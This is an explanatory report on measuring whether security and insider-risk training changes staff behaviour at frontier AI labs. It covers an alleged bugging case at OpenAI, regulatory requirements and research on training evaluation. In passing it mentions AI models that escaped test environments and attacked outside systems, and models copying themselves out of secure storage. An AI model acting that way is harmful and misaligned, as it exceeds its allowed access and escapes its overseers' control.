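# Measuring whether security and insider-risk training changes what staff at frontier AI developers do

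## What staff security training at AI developers is meant to prevent

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees work every day with information that competitors, criminals and governments want. Like banks and hospitals, these companies therefore teach staff to protect secrets, recognise deception and speak up when a colleague's conduct looks dangerous. Employers usually cite the completion rate as proof of this training. It is the share of assigned staff whose records show a finished course. A rate of 98 percent shows that nearly everyone clicked through to the end, but not whether anyone acts differently afterwards, which is harder to establish.

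### What the labs hold

Security staff worry most about the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, which developers adjust during model training until the outputs are good. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it, and can remove the developer's safeguards with a little further training.

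Training methods include which data the developer used, in what order and with which settings, and which ideas failed. Much of this is recorded in code and research notes, but staff can reveal a useful part of it in conversation. A rival who hears that one approach works can skip months of failed experiments. Unreleased plans, such as launch dates, deals and work for governments, are even easier to pass on, though they lose their value sooner.

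Someone stealing model weights has to reach protected storage and move a very large amount of data out of it, while someone stealing methods or plans may need only to listen.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI personnel found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was hidden in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI estimated that it had been installed on about 28 September. Meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. The company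 then dismissed him.

Prosecutors still have to prove who put the recorder there and why. According to their complaint, as summarised by the news site Bot Mutiny in *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), security cameras filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it. On 5 October, when OpenAI already had the device, he allegedly went in and seemed to look behind the television. Prosecutors allege that he left a bag in another room the same day, and that security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder. They also allege that he had earlier used a productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars.

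Further allegations came during the fight over bail. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* that OpenAI called the device sophisticated and built to evade detection, and said it had evidence of plans for more devices. In November, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also accused the former employee of uploading files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographing confidential files.

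The charge is much narrower than these claims. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets. In a motion for his release, his lawyers said the government had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the motion "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026, citing CNBC).

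Judge Alex Tse, who had kept Alfozan in jail in October as a flight risk, ordered his release on 24 November on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, in a quote that AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) took from the New York Times. The conditions include an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, which presented the ruling as a finding that the evidence of spying was too thin. AFP's account is more careful and probably the better guide. The hearing settled whether Alfozan would wait for trial in jail, and the judge did not think an interception charge justified that. No court has yet decided whether he planted anything.

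If the allegations are true, a yearly course was never likely to change the accused man's mind, but it might have changed what his colleagues did when they saw him near a room where he had no business. The Department of Justice credits "OpenAI personnel" with the discovery, which could mean a planned security sweep or an employee who happened to look behind a television. Training could have contributed only in the second case, and only if a course had taught the employee to look.

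### Three routes by which staff lose secrets

Security specialists use the term insider risk for the general problem that someone with authorised access may cause harm, whether on purpose, through carelessness or under pressure. The recording device, if prosecutors are right, is an example of deliberate theft. Deliberate disclosure, such as passing internal documents to a journalist or a competitor, is another intentional form. People who do these things already know the rules, so teaching them the rules again achieves little. Training can at most make them more afraid of being caught and make the colleagues around them more likely to notice.

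Staff who mean no harm can still be deceived or pressured into giving someone access or information, which is called social engineering. Its most common form is phishing, a fraudulent message that asks the reader to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Fiegerman (2024) reported a China-linked phishing attempt on OpenAI's employees. Job applicants may also use deception to get hired. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the filing alongside other recent cases, including that of a Russian whom prosecutors charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

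Staff can find it hard to recognise when they are being pressured, because much of the pressure looks like ordinary professional life. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to a new AI venture, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Taken alone, this is a job offer and a sensible reply, and researchers in this industry get such offers all the time. If a course told staff to report every such approach, the security team would get too many reports to handle, but telling staff to use their judgement would not help them with the difficult cases.

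The remaining incidents that training is meant to prevent come from carelessness, such as when an engineer pastes an access key into a shared document or somebody mentions a launch date on a train. The harm a slip can do depends on how much the person has access to. Reuters reported on staff access at OpenAI in early November 2026, in an investigation that AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. The repository's disorder may once have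 deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

OpenAI disputes how much this exposed. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. One of the five people agreed that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. The account of wide access comes from unnamed sources, but OpenAI's reply does not contradict it.

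### Staff who warned, and what came of it

The same five people said that some employees had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that staff took their worries to top leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

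*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (New York Times, 2026) describes two employees who emailed warnings to top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The warnings were chiefly about security in model testing, a problem related to theft by staff but distinct from it. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Fortune (2024) reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo after a breach, saying that the company did too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him but denied that the firing was connected to the memo. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that he was fired over an alleged leak to journalists.

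These episodes make the effect of training harder to measure. Security courses ask employees to report what worries them, and some employees at OpenAI did so without being prompted by a course. If management does nothing in response, staff may learn to stop reporting, and the number of reports will then fall however good the course is. The Aschenbrenner dispute adds another difficulty, because the same person can appear in the records as both a source of warnings and a suspected leaker.

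### What the training consists of, and what surrounds it

Labs publish little about their courses, but corporate training commonly has four parts. All staff take an online course once a year, typically an hour or less of slides and video with a short quiz. Through the year, the security team sends simulated phishing messages and often assigns extra lessons to those who click. This is the only part that observes what staff do. An insider-threat module describes warning signs in colleagues, such as unusual interest in projects outside their job, and explains how to report them. People who can access model weights get additional rules, such as working only on approved machines and getting a second person's consent before touching protected files.

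Training is also one defence among several, and probably not the one labs spend most on. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, to watch its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. OpenAI has different entry rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

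OpenAI has also been changing its systems. According to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. On 2 November, the company announced a security sprint with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Researchers consulted for DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026) also concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

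There is a good case for access controls, because a control that stops an engineer from opening a file works whether or not she remembers her training. But controls still leave much to human choice, since somebody must be able to open the file and no access system can stop a person from talking. New controls also make training harder to evaluate. If a lab introduces a course in the same months in which it restricts access to its repositories and hires investigators, any of these changes could have caused a drop in incidents.

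### Four levels of result

In 1959 the American scholar Donald Kirkpatrick set out a model that divides the results of training into four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and organisational results.

A researcher at a lab might take the yearly security course in March and give it five stars, which is reaction. She passes the quiz at the end, which is learning, meaning that she can pick the right answer when she knows it is a test. In June the security team sends her a message that appears to come from the IT department and asks for her login code, to see what she will do. She refuses and reports it, which is behaviour. By December nobody has leaked anything from the lab, which is the organisational result.

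A count of refusals like hers is a behavioural measure, meaning it records what people do at work or in a realistic unannounced test rather than what they say or how they score in a quiz. It is the most useful evidence in the story, but it doesn't by itself show that the course worked. She might have refused even in February, before the course, or guessed that the message was a test. To credit the course, the lab would need to know how similar people behaved without it.

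A year without a serious leak is weak evidence that training works, because such leaks are rare even without effective training. For example, a hypothetical lab that averages one serious leak every five years has about an 82 percent chance of getting through any given year without one. Training that halved the risk would raise that chance only to about 90 percent.

The completion figures also included the researcher in March, before she refused anything. They would have included her even if she had hated the course, guessed at the quiz until she passed, and handed over her login code in June. The completion rate therefore measures none of the four levels, not even reaction, which requires asking her what she thought of the course.

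When a course ends in a compulsory quiz, completing it is evidence of learning, but that evidence is only as good as the questions and the number of attempts that the software allows. The better reason to track completion is that a course cannot help people who never took it, so an evaluator needs to know who did. An auditor can also check completion against a list of names, which partly explains why so many rules require only completion.

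## What laws, codes and company policies require, and what they accept as proof

A rule about staff training can require an activity (giving a course), a record (showing who took it) or a result (staff who report a suspicious visitor). Most of the rules that apply to frontier AI developers require only an activity and a record of it. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring results, but the relevant clause doesn't mention training.

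### The wording of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models, and the infrastructure they run on, with adequate cybersecurity, but it does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the detail, mainly in its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, according to an accompanying statement (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

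An appendix on security pairs each objective with a measure for reaching it. One objective for insiders is "awareness of the risk of insider threats", and its measure is "the provision of training on recognising and reporting insider threats". The measure requires only that training be provided, and Kirkpatrick's model classifies awareness as learning rather than behaviour. A lab could therefore meet both in full without knowing whether its staff would report a threat.

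The Code defines insider threats more broadly than most courses do. Its definition covers hostile acts by AI models and by people with access, including senior management, as well as accidental leaks. A module about disgruntled colleagues therefore leaves out engineers who expose weights by mistake and models that try to copy themselves out of secure storage.

Companies may replace any listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the alternative in the Model Report, an account of a model's risks and safeguards that goes to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. This gives companies a reason to keep a listed measure even when an alternative would produce better evidence. Suppose one lab gives everyone an hour of slides each year, while another drops the slides and runs unannounced exercises in which a colleague, by arrangement,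 asks for access he should not have. The first lab can simply report that it has done what the appendix lists. The second has to explain why its exercises create awareness, although only it has evidence of what its staff do.

The AI Office has grounds to read the Code more strictly than that. Every Model Report must describe how the security measures meet the company's Security Goal, a statement of which attackers the company means to withstand. The Code also calls for its provisions to be interpreted by their purpose, and defines an "appropriate" measure as one suitable and necessary for achieving that purpose. If a lab's staff kept falling for simulated attacks, the AI Office could fairly ask why the company considered its training slides suitable.

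The Security Goal also sets a minimum difficulty for tests. It must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and the Code describes those outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. Many companies use a crude mass mailing as their phishing exercise, which gives a lab very little evidence of how its staff would fare against such a team.

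The clause in the Code that comes closest to requiring a test of behaviour is in the appendix's section on assurance, which means checking that the other measures work. It calls for "validation of insider threat security mitigations, through periodic personnel integrity testing". An integrity test is a staged situation that checks whether staff follow the rules when they believe it is real. The insider-threat measures include training and background checks on people who can access unreleased weights, so on a plain reading integrity tests should show whether the training works. The Code does not specify how often to test, how many people to test, or what score is good enough. A lab could therefore claim to comply by testing five volunteers every other year, though the results would be weak evidence that its measures work.

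The Code lists reducing the risk of social engineering as an objective, but the measure it names is email filtering, which does not stop attempts made by phone or in person. The appendix does not require anyone to train staff against fraudulent messages or to send them simulated ones.

The Code is far more demanding about tests of AI models. It requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which its glossary defines as including large enough samples, statistical power (a good chance of detecting an effect that exists), control of confounding variables, and results that others can reproduce. Evaluators must also test how well safety measures hold up under attack, and the Model Report must state those measures' limitations. The corresponding paragraph on security measures requires a description of how they meet the goal but does not mention limitations. A lab that applied the Code's standard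 for model tests to its staff tests would have most of what it needs for a good evaluation, but no one requires labs to do this.

A measure on risk culture also includes results among its examples of a healthy culture. Some of the examples are activities, such as telling workers every year about the whistleblower policy. Another is a self-reported result, that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns and aware of the channels for doing so. The most useful example for an evaluator is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on the reports, because this is conduct a lab can count. However, the measure covers concerns about systemic risk from models, so a report of a stranger in a meeting room falls outside it. A high number of reports may also reflect either trust in the channel or a year with more problems to report.

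### Who follows the Code, and who can check

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Even adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as stated in its objectives.

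The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download, on the sensible ground that a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations. Through the AI Office it can demand documents, get access to models and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies received them and that the questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator,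 wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models got extra questions on the article of the Act that contains the cybersecurity duty.

The AI Office's requests matter more for staff training than the fines do. A lab must keep records of its risk processes, measures and key decisions to show the office on request, and it must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed. If the office asks how a lab knows that its insider-threat training works, the lab will have to answer from the records it has kept, which at most companies are attendance lists.

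The Code also requires signatories to report serious incidents. A signatory that learns one of its models was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, has five days to send an initial report. Staff behaviour affects this duty indirectly, because the five days start only when the company becomes aware of the breach, possibly through an employee. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool. Reports made through it will not appear in the employer's count of internal reports, so a falling count could mean that employees are raising concerns elsewhere.

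### The AI-literacy duty

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has also required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as best they can, that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skill and knowledge to use such systems sensibly. Under the Commission's guidance, a company needs no certificate, can keep an internal record of its training as proof, and does not have to measure what employees know. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this requirement for companies and having the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy instead.

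With or without that change, the article has little to do with theft or deception. It overlaps with security when staff use AI tools with secret material, for example by pasting unreleased code into an outside chatbot.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closer to setting a completion rate than any other statute written for frontier AI developers. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn about serious dangers, and it requires developers to tell them about that protection. A developer can either keep a notice on display in the workplace and make sure that new and remote staff get the same information, or send these employees a written notice at least once a year and make sure that every one of them receives and acknowledges it. An acknowledgement, like a completed course, does not prove that an employee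 could name the reporting channel a month later.

The same law requires the largest developers to run an internal channel through which these employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its response, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. A lab that meets these deadlines will have dated records of who was told what, and can use them to work out how many reports came in and how long each took to resolve. These records are better evidence about reporting than the signed notices, though the law does not require anyone to analyse them. They are not evidence about espionage, because the protected disclosures concern catastrophic danger and breaches of the law itself.

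New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish a written account of how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require training.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". OpenAI estimates that someone planted a recorder in its conference room the day before. The two-page accord, including a page of signatures, creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

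The "morally binding" accord that President Trump and technology companies signed commits the companies to four layers of control, none of which deals with employees, insider risk or stolen weights. First, the companies will run internal controls on what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and will keep models from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team will check that those controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator will check independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they identify. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both describe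 the layers in detail, with long quotations.

The omission is easy to explain, because the accord followed a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests, and it was written with models in mind. But its structure would suit staff security fairly well, because it has an outside auditor check whether controls "are operating as intended", which is a test of results. A lab could add its insider-risk programme to the auditor's list without anyone's permission. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and could use those meetings to make the change together.

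The accord may still be weak. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before, and that some experts found the language vague. Nobody outside the companies can use the accord to compel an audit.

### What the companies have promised

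The labs' own safety frameworks describe the protections a model needs once it reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to specifying an outcome in its 2025 versions, which called for models at one level to be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal the weights. But the May 2025 version excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the standard for that level, so a training programme that failed to catch them would not have breached it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

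Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write a report on a model's safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and advises the leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The evidence therefore only has to persuade people inside the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, expressed its security goals using levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

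System cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, mostly cover tests of the model itself. None of these three companies is known to have published results from its staff security training, such as failure rates in phishing exercises or outcomes of integrity tests. They have some reason for caution, since an attacker could use a published failure rate to estimate how many people to target. That reason does not apply to sharing the figures confidentially with a regulator or auditor.

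RAND's levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five grades, from amateurs to the most capable states, and described the defences needed against each. The EU Code names the report as guidance that companies may measure themselves against. Several of the report's main recommendations concern people, including setting up an insider-threat programme, cutting the number of staff who can reach the weights, and bringing in skilled outsiders to attack the company as a test. These tests provide evidence of how staff behave if the attackers may try to deceive employees as well as break into computers. Companies often exclude employees from the tests to spare them embarrassment, in which case the results show nothing about training.

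The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, issues security guidance to its members. The guidance is voluntary and specifies no evidence that an outsider could demand to see.

### Guidance that asks whether training worked

Two American government documents, neither of them about AI, are better on proof than anything written for the labs.

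The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets security standards for US federal agencies, and many private companies copy them. Its main catalogue of controls has a requirement similar to the EU's, that agencies train people to recognise and report potential signs of insider threat. Agencies must also document the training and keep a record for each person, which is the usual practice in corporate security. The catalogue also includes practical exercises that simulate incidents, but these are optional. NIST's guide to running training programmes, Special Publication 800-50 (revised September 2024), describes a cycle that ends with assessment and improvement, in which the organisation uses what it measures in one round to shape the next. Attendance records alone don't cover that last stage.

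The US Justice Department has the most direct questions about whether training works. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, last updated in September 2024, guides prosecutors deciding how to treat a company after wrongdoing. They should ask how the company measured its training's effectiveness, whether it tested employees on what they had learned, what it did about those who failed, and whether it evaluated the training's effect on employees' behavior. They should also ask whether the company has checked that employees know about its hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether it has followed a report from start to finish to see what happens.

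The guidance applies when the company itself is under investigation, but in a case of insider theft the lab is normally the victim. In the Alfozan case, for example, prosecutors have no need to ask how good OpenAI's security course was. Prosecutors would ask about training if a lab faced charges of its own, say for breaking export controls, but the lab could answer the question about effectiveness with quiz scores, since the guidance does not prescribe a method. The guidance is useful to an evaluator as a list of questions that a government has already judged reasonable.

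### Evidence that would meet each requirement

In most rows below, the behavioural evidence would supplement what the rule already accepts. It could replace the listed measure only under the EU Code, which lets a lab use an alternative if the lab justifies it. The report rate is the share of people who report a suspicious message or event to the security team.

| Requirement or guidance | What it asks for | Evidence it accepts | Behavioural evidence that would also serve |
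|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, insider-threat training | Activity, with awareness as the objective | A statement in the Model Report that the lab provides the training | Report rate in unannounced exercises with staged warning signs |
| EU Code, integrity testing | Activity meant to validate a result | An account of periodic tests, with no pass mark | The share of tested staff who followed the rule, with the number tested and how the lab chose them |
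| EU Code, social engineering | Activity | Email filtering | Report rate for simulated phishing messages |
| EU Code, risk culture | Examples of activities and results | Survey findings, use of reporting channels, a yearly notice | Number of internal reports and the time until somebody acted on each |
| AI Act, AI literacy | Activity | An internal record of training | Counts of confidential material pasted into unapproved AI tools |
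| California SB 53, notice of rights | Record | A notice on display, or yearly acknowledgements | The share of covered staff who can find and use the channel when asked without warning; the notice remains compulsory |
| White House accord | Activity, with outside checks on results | Audits of controls on models | None for staff, unless a lab adds insider-risk controls to the audit |
| RAND recommendations | Activity | An insider-threat programme, few people with access, outside attack tests | How staff respond when the outside testers try to deceive them |
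| NIST control catalogue | Activity and record | A training record for each person | Results of practical exercises |
| Justice Department guidance | Result | Whatever the company used to measure effectiveness, including tests of knowledge | A difference in behaviour between trained staff and comparable staff not yet trained |

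## Why completion, satisfaction and quiz scores say little about behaviour

Researchers have tested the links between training, learning, behaviour and organisational results in ordinary workplaces for decades and found most of them weak. Employers who rely on completion records, satisfaction forms and quizzes usually assume that staff who finish a course learn something, that staff who learn something act differently, and that the company then loses fewer secrets. Kirkpatrick's four levels seem to fit this assumption because they run in order from reaction to organisational results. If every link held, a lab could measure the early levels, which is easier, and infer the later ones.

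### How well one level predicts the next

The best-known figures come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998), a US Air Force report that followed a 1997 journal version. It pooled 111 correlations from 34 earlier studies. It divided reaction into enjoyment of the course and judgements of its usefulness, and learning into knowledge straight after the course, knowledge some time later, and skill shown during training. A correlation of 0 means one measure is no help in predicting another, and a correlation of 1 means it predicts the other perfectly.

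| What the trainer measures | Average correlation with later behaviour on the job | Correlations pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the course | 0.07 | 6 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.18 | 3 |
| Enjoyment and usefulness in one score | 0.21 | 9 |
| Knowledge straight after the course | 0.11 | 16 |
| Knowledge some time later | 0.08 | 4 |
| Skill shown during training | 0.18 | 7 |

Suppose a lab picked the 500 employees with the best quiz scores out of 1,000. If quiz scores and behaviour on the job have a correlation of 0.11 and both follow a bell curve, about 268 of those picked would also be among the 500 who behave best. Random selection would get about 250. Quizzes that people can retake until they pass probably predict behaviour even less well, because everyone ends up with the same result.

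Better quiz questions help a little. Measures at different levels had an average correlation of 0.16 when both closely matched the course content, and 0.04 when only one did. A question about whom to call if you find a stranger in a meeting room is therefore more useful than one about the definition of insider risk.

Enjoyment barely correlated with knowledge straight after the course (0.02). The few correlations that Alliger and colleagues found between trainees' reactions and what they retained averaged 0.04, although Jayatilaka, Beu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* that enjoying a course correlates strongly with remembering it.

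Trainees' opinions about usefulness did better, predicting behaviour at least as well as knowledge tests did. This is probably because trainees know the job they are going back to. An engineer can pass a quiz on approved file-transfer tools while knowing that the approved tool fails on files as large as hers. If the lab asks whether she will be able to follow the rule, she may report the problem. The figure for usefulness alone is based on only three correlations, so it justifies little more than adding the question to the form.

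None of this shows that the courses failed, because a course could improve everybody's behaviour by the same amount and quiz scores would still be useless for picking out who behaves best. To find out whether training changes behaviour on average, researchers have to compare trained people with untrained ones. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) set out to do this in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, using 397 results from 162 sources. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The averages were nearly identical at all four levels, at 0.60 for reaction, 0.63 for learning, and 0.62 for both behaviour and organisational results.

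The averages are weak evidence that the chain holds, because they come from different studies, and a study that measured only knowledge may have looked at a very different course from one that measured only behaviour. In the seventeen studies that measured both, the effect was 0.66 on learning and 0.44 on behaviour, a third smaller. The paper's text puts the average drop at 0.77, which its table does not support. Evaluators typically measured behaviour about four months after the course, usually through supervisors' ratings or objective indicators.

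The estimates for behaviour also varied widely between courses, from close to nothing to more than a full standard deviation. Nearly all the results came from journal articles, and journals tend to favour studies that found an effect. Even so, there is good evidence that workplace training can change what people do by a moderate amount. A lab that wants to know whether its own course is effective has to look at behaviour, because quiz scores don't show whether behaviour changed.

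### Holton's objection and Kirkpatrick's reply

In 1996 Ed Holton, a scholar of human resource development, criticised Kirkpatrick's four levels in "The Flawed Four-Level Evaluation Model". He argued that they are a taxonomy of outcomes, and that a model must also explain what causes those outcomes. The levels leave out trainees' motivation and ability, their attitudes to the job, and the conditions they return to at work. An evaluator who finds good quiz scores but bad behaviour therefore can't use the levels to work out why.

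Kirkpatrick (1996), in *Invited reaction*, replied that he had never called his framework a model. Companies such as Motorola had, and he did not mind which word people used as long as the framework helped them. But he insisted that it shows the relationships among the levels. Years later, in a joint interview with Jack Phillips, another evaluation specialist, he described his main contribution more modestly, as "breaking down the subject of evaluation into meaningful terms" (ATD's *The Evaluation Heavyweight Match*).

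Kirkpatrick's levels are best treated as a vocabulary. They let a security manager and an auditor agree that passing a quiz and refusing a request for a login code are different kinds of evidence. The relationships Kirkpatrick defended between the levels have to be measured, and the correlations in the table above are strong evidence against treating a good result at one level as proof of a good result at the next.

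### What happens between the course and the job

Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford had supplied much of the missing explanation in 1988. They studied transfer, which is the continued use on the job of what people learned in training. *The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011) summarises Baldwin and Ford's account and uses it to organise the later evidence. Transfer requires generalisation, meaning that people apply a lesson in situations unlike the examples in the course, and maintenance, meaning that they keep doing so. Suppose a course shows an engineer a fake message from the IT department. She has generalised the lesson if she is equally wary of a caller who claims to be a recruiter, and maintained it if she is still wary months later.

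Baldwin and Ford named three influences on whether training transfers to the job: the trainees themselves, the design of the training, and the work environment. All three affect what people learn, but they also affect transfer directly, and a quiz can't measure that. Suppose a lab requires two people to consent before anyone touches protected files, and everyone has passed the test on this rule. If a team leader sighs whenever someone asks for a second signature, the team will soon stop asking, but its quiz scores will not change.

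Staff also need opportunities to use what they learned, and these are rarer for security training. Employees can practise a new spreadsheet skill daily, but most may go years without seeing a colleague do anything that looks like espionage. Grossman and Salas recommend follow-up after the course, such as feedback and reviews of how people handled real events.

*Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) pooled 89 studies to find which of these influences matter most. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor, and an earlier meta-analysis had put its correlation with transfer at 0.43. Conscientiousness and supervisors' support also predicted transfer, but age, education and experience did not. Knowledge after training was also a positive predictor, consistent with Alliger's small positive figures.

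The result for ability makes quiz scores harder to interpret. Able people tend to do well on tests and to apply what they were taught, so if a lab's top scorers behave well, the cause may be its hiring rather than its training. The result for supervisors is more useful because a lab can change how its managers behave, but completion records don't include information about that behaviour.

Trainers call a skill closed if people should perform it the same way every time, like locking a screen, and open if it leaves room for judgement, like responding to a flattering stranger at a conference. Motivation and confidence predicted transfer more strongly for open skills. Most of what a lab teaches about social engineering is an open skill, but multiple-choice quizzes are best suited to closed ones.

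Researchers most often measure transfer by asking trainees whether they use what they learned, according to QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a summary by a US centre that studies the child-welfare workforce. This method works poorly for security training, because an employee who gave a login code to an impostor may not know she was deceived and may still believe that she follows the rules.

QIC-WD also separates typical transfer, which is what people do when nobody prompts them or seems to be watching, from maximum transfer, which is what they can do when they are trying. A quiz or an announced exercise measures maximum transfer, not the typical behaviour an attacker would encounter.

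The training method that produces better scores in class can produce worse performance afterwards. *The State of Transfer of Training Research* (Baldwin, Ford and Blume) describes a college baseball team whose coach tried two kinds of batting practice. One group faced 15 fastballs, then 15 curveballs, then 15 changeups. The other faced the same 45 pitches in mixed order, without knowing what was coming. The first group hit better in practice but worse in games. Learners and trainers generally say they prefer practice in blocks and believe they learn more from it, so satisfaction scores would also have favoured the worse method.

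An online module that shows ten fraudulent messages in a row under the heading "Phishing" is blocked practice. Staff can get all ten right from the heading alone, but at work they would have to notice one fraudulent message among a hundred legitimate ones.

### Evidence from workplace safety

Among well-researched kinds of training, safety training in factories, hospitals and building sites is the closest parallel to security and insider-risk training. It too is often compulsory, deals with carelessness under pressure and aims to prevent rare harm. But security training also has to deal with attackers who study the staff and look for the weakest one. Findings about safety training therefore apply better to slips, such as pasting an access key into a shared document, than to deception or theft.

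*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson et al., 2012) examined 22 randomised trials. It found strong evidence that training improved how safely people worked, but insufficient evidence that it reduced injuries, illness or symptoms. It concluded that workplaces should keep training people without expecting large effects on health.

The evidence was insufficient, but the training may still reduce serious injuries, which are so infrequent that a trial needs a great many workers to detect a change. Even so, the last link of Kirkpatrick's chain remained unproven in workplace safety, where accidents are far more common than thefts are at any lab.

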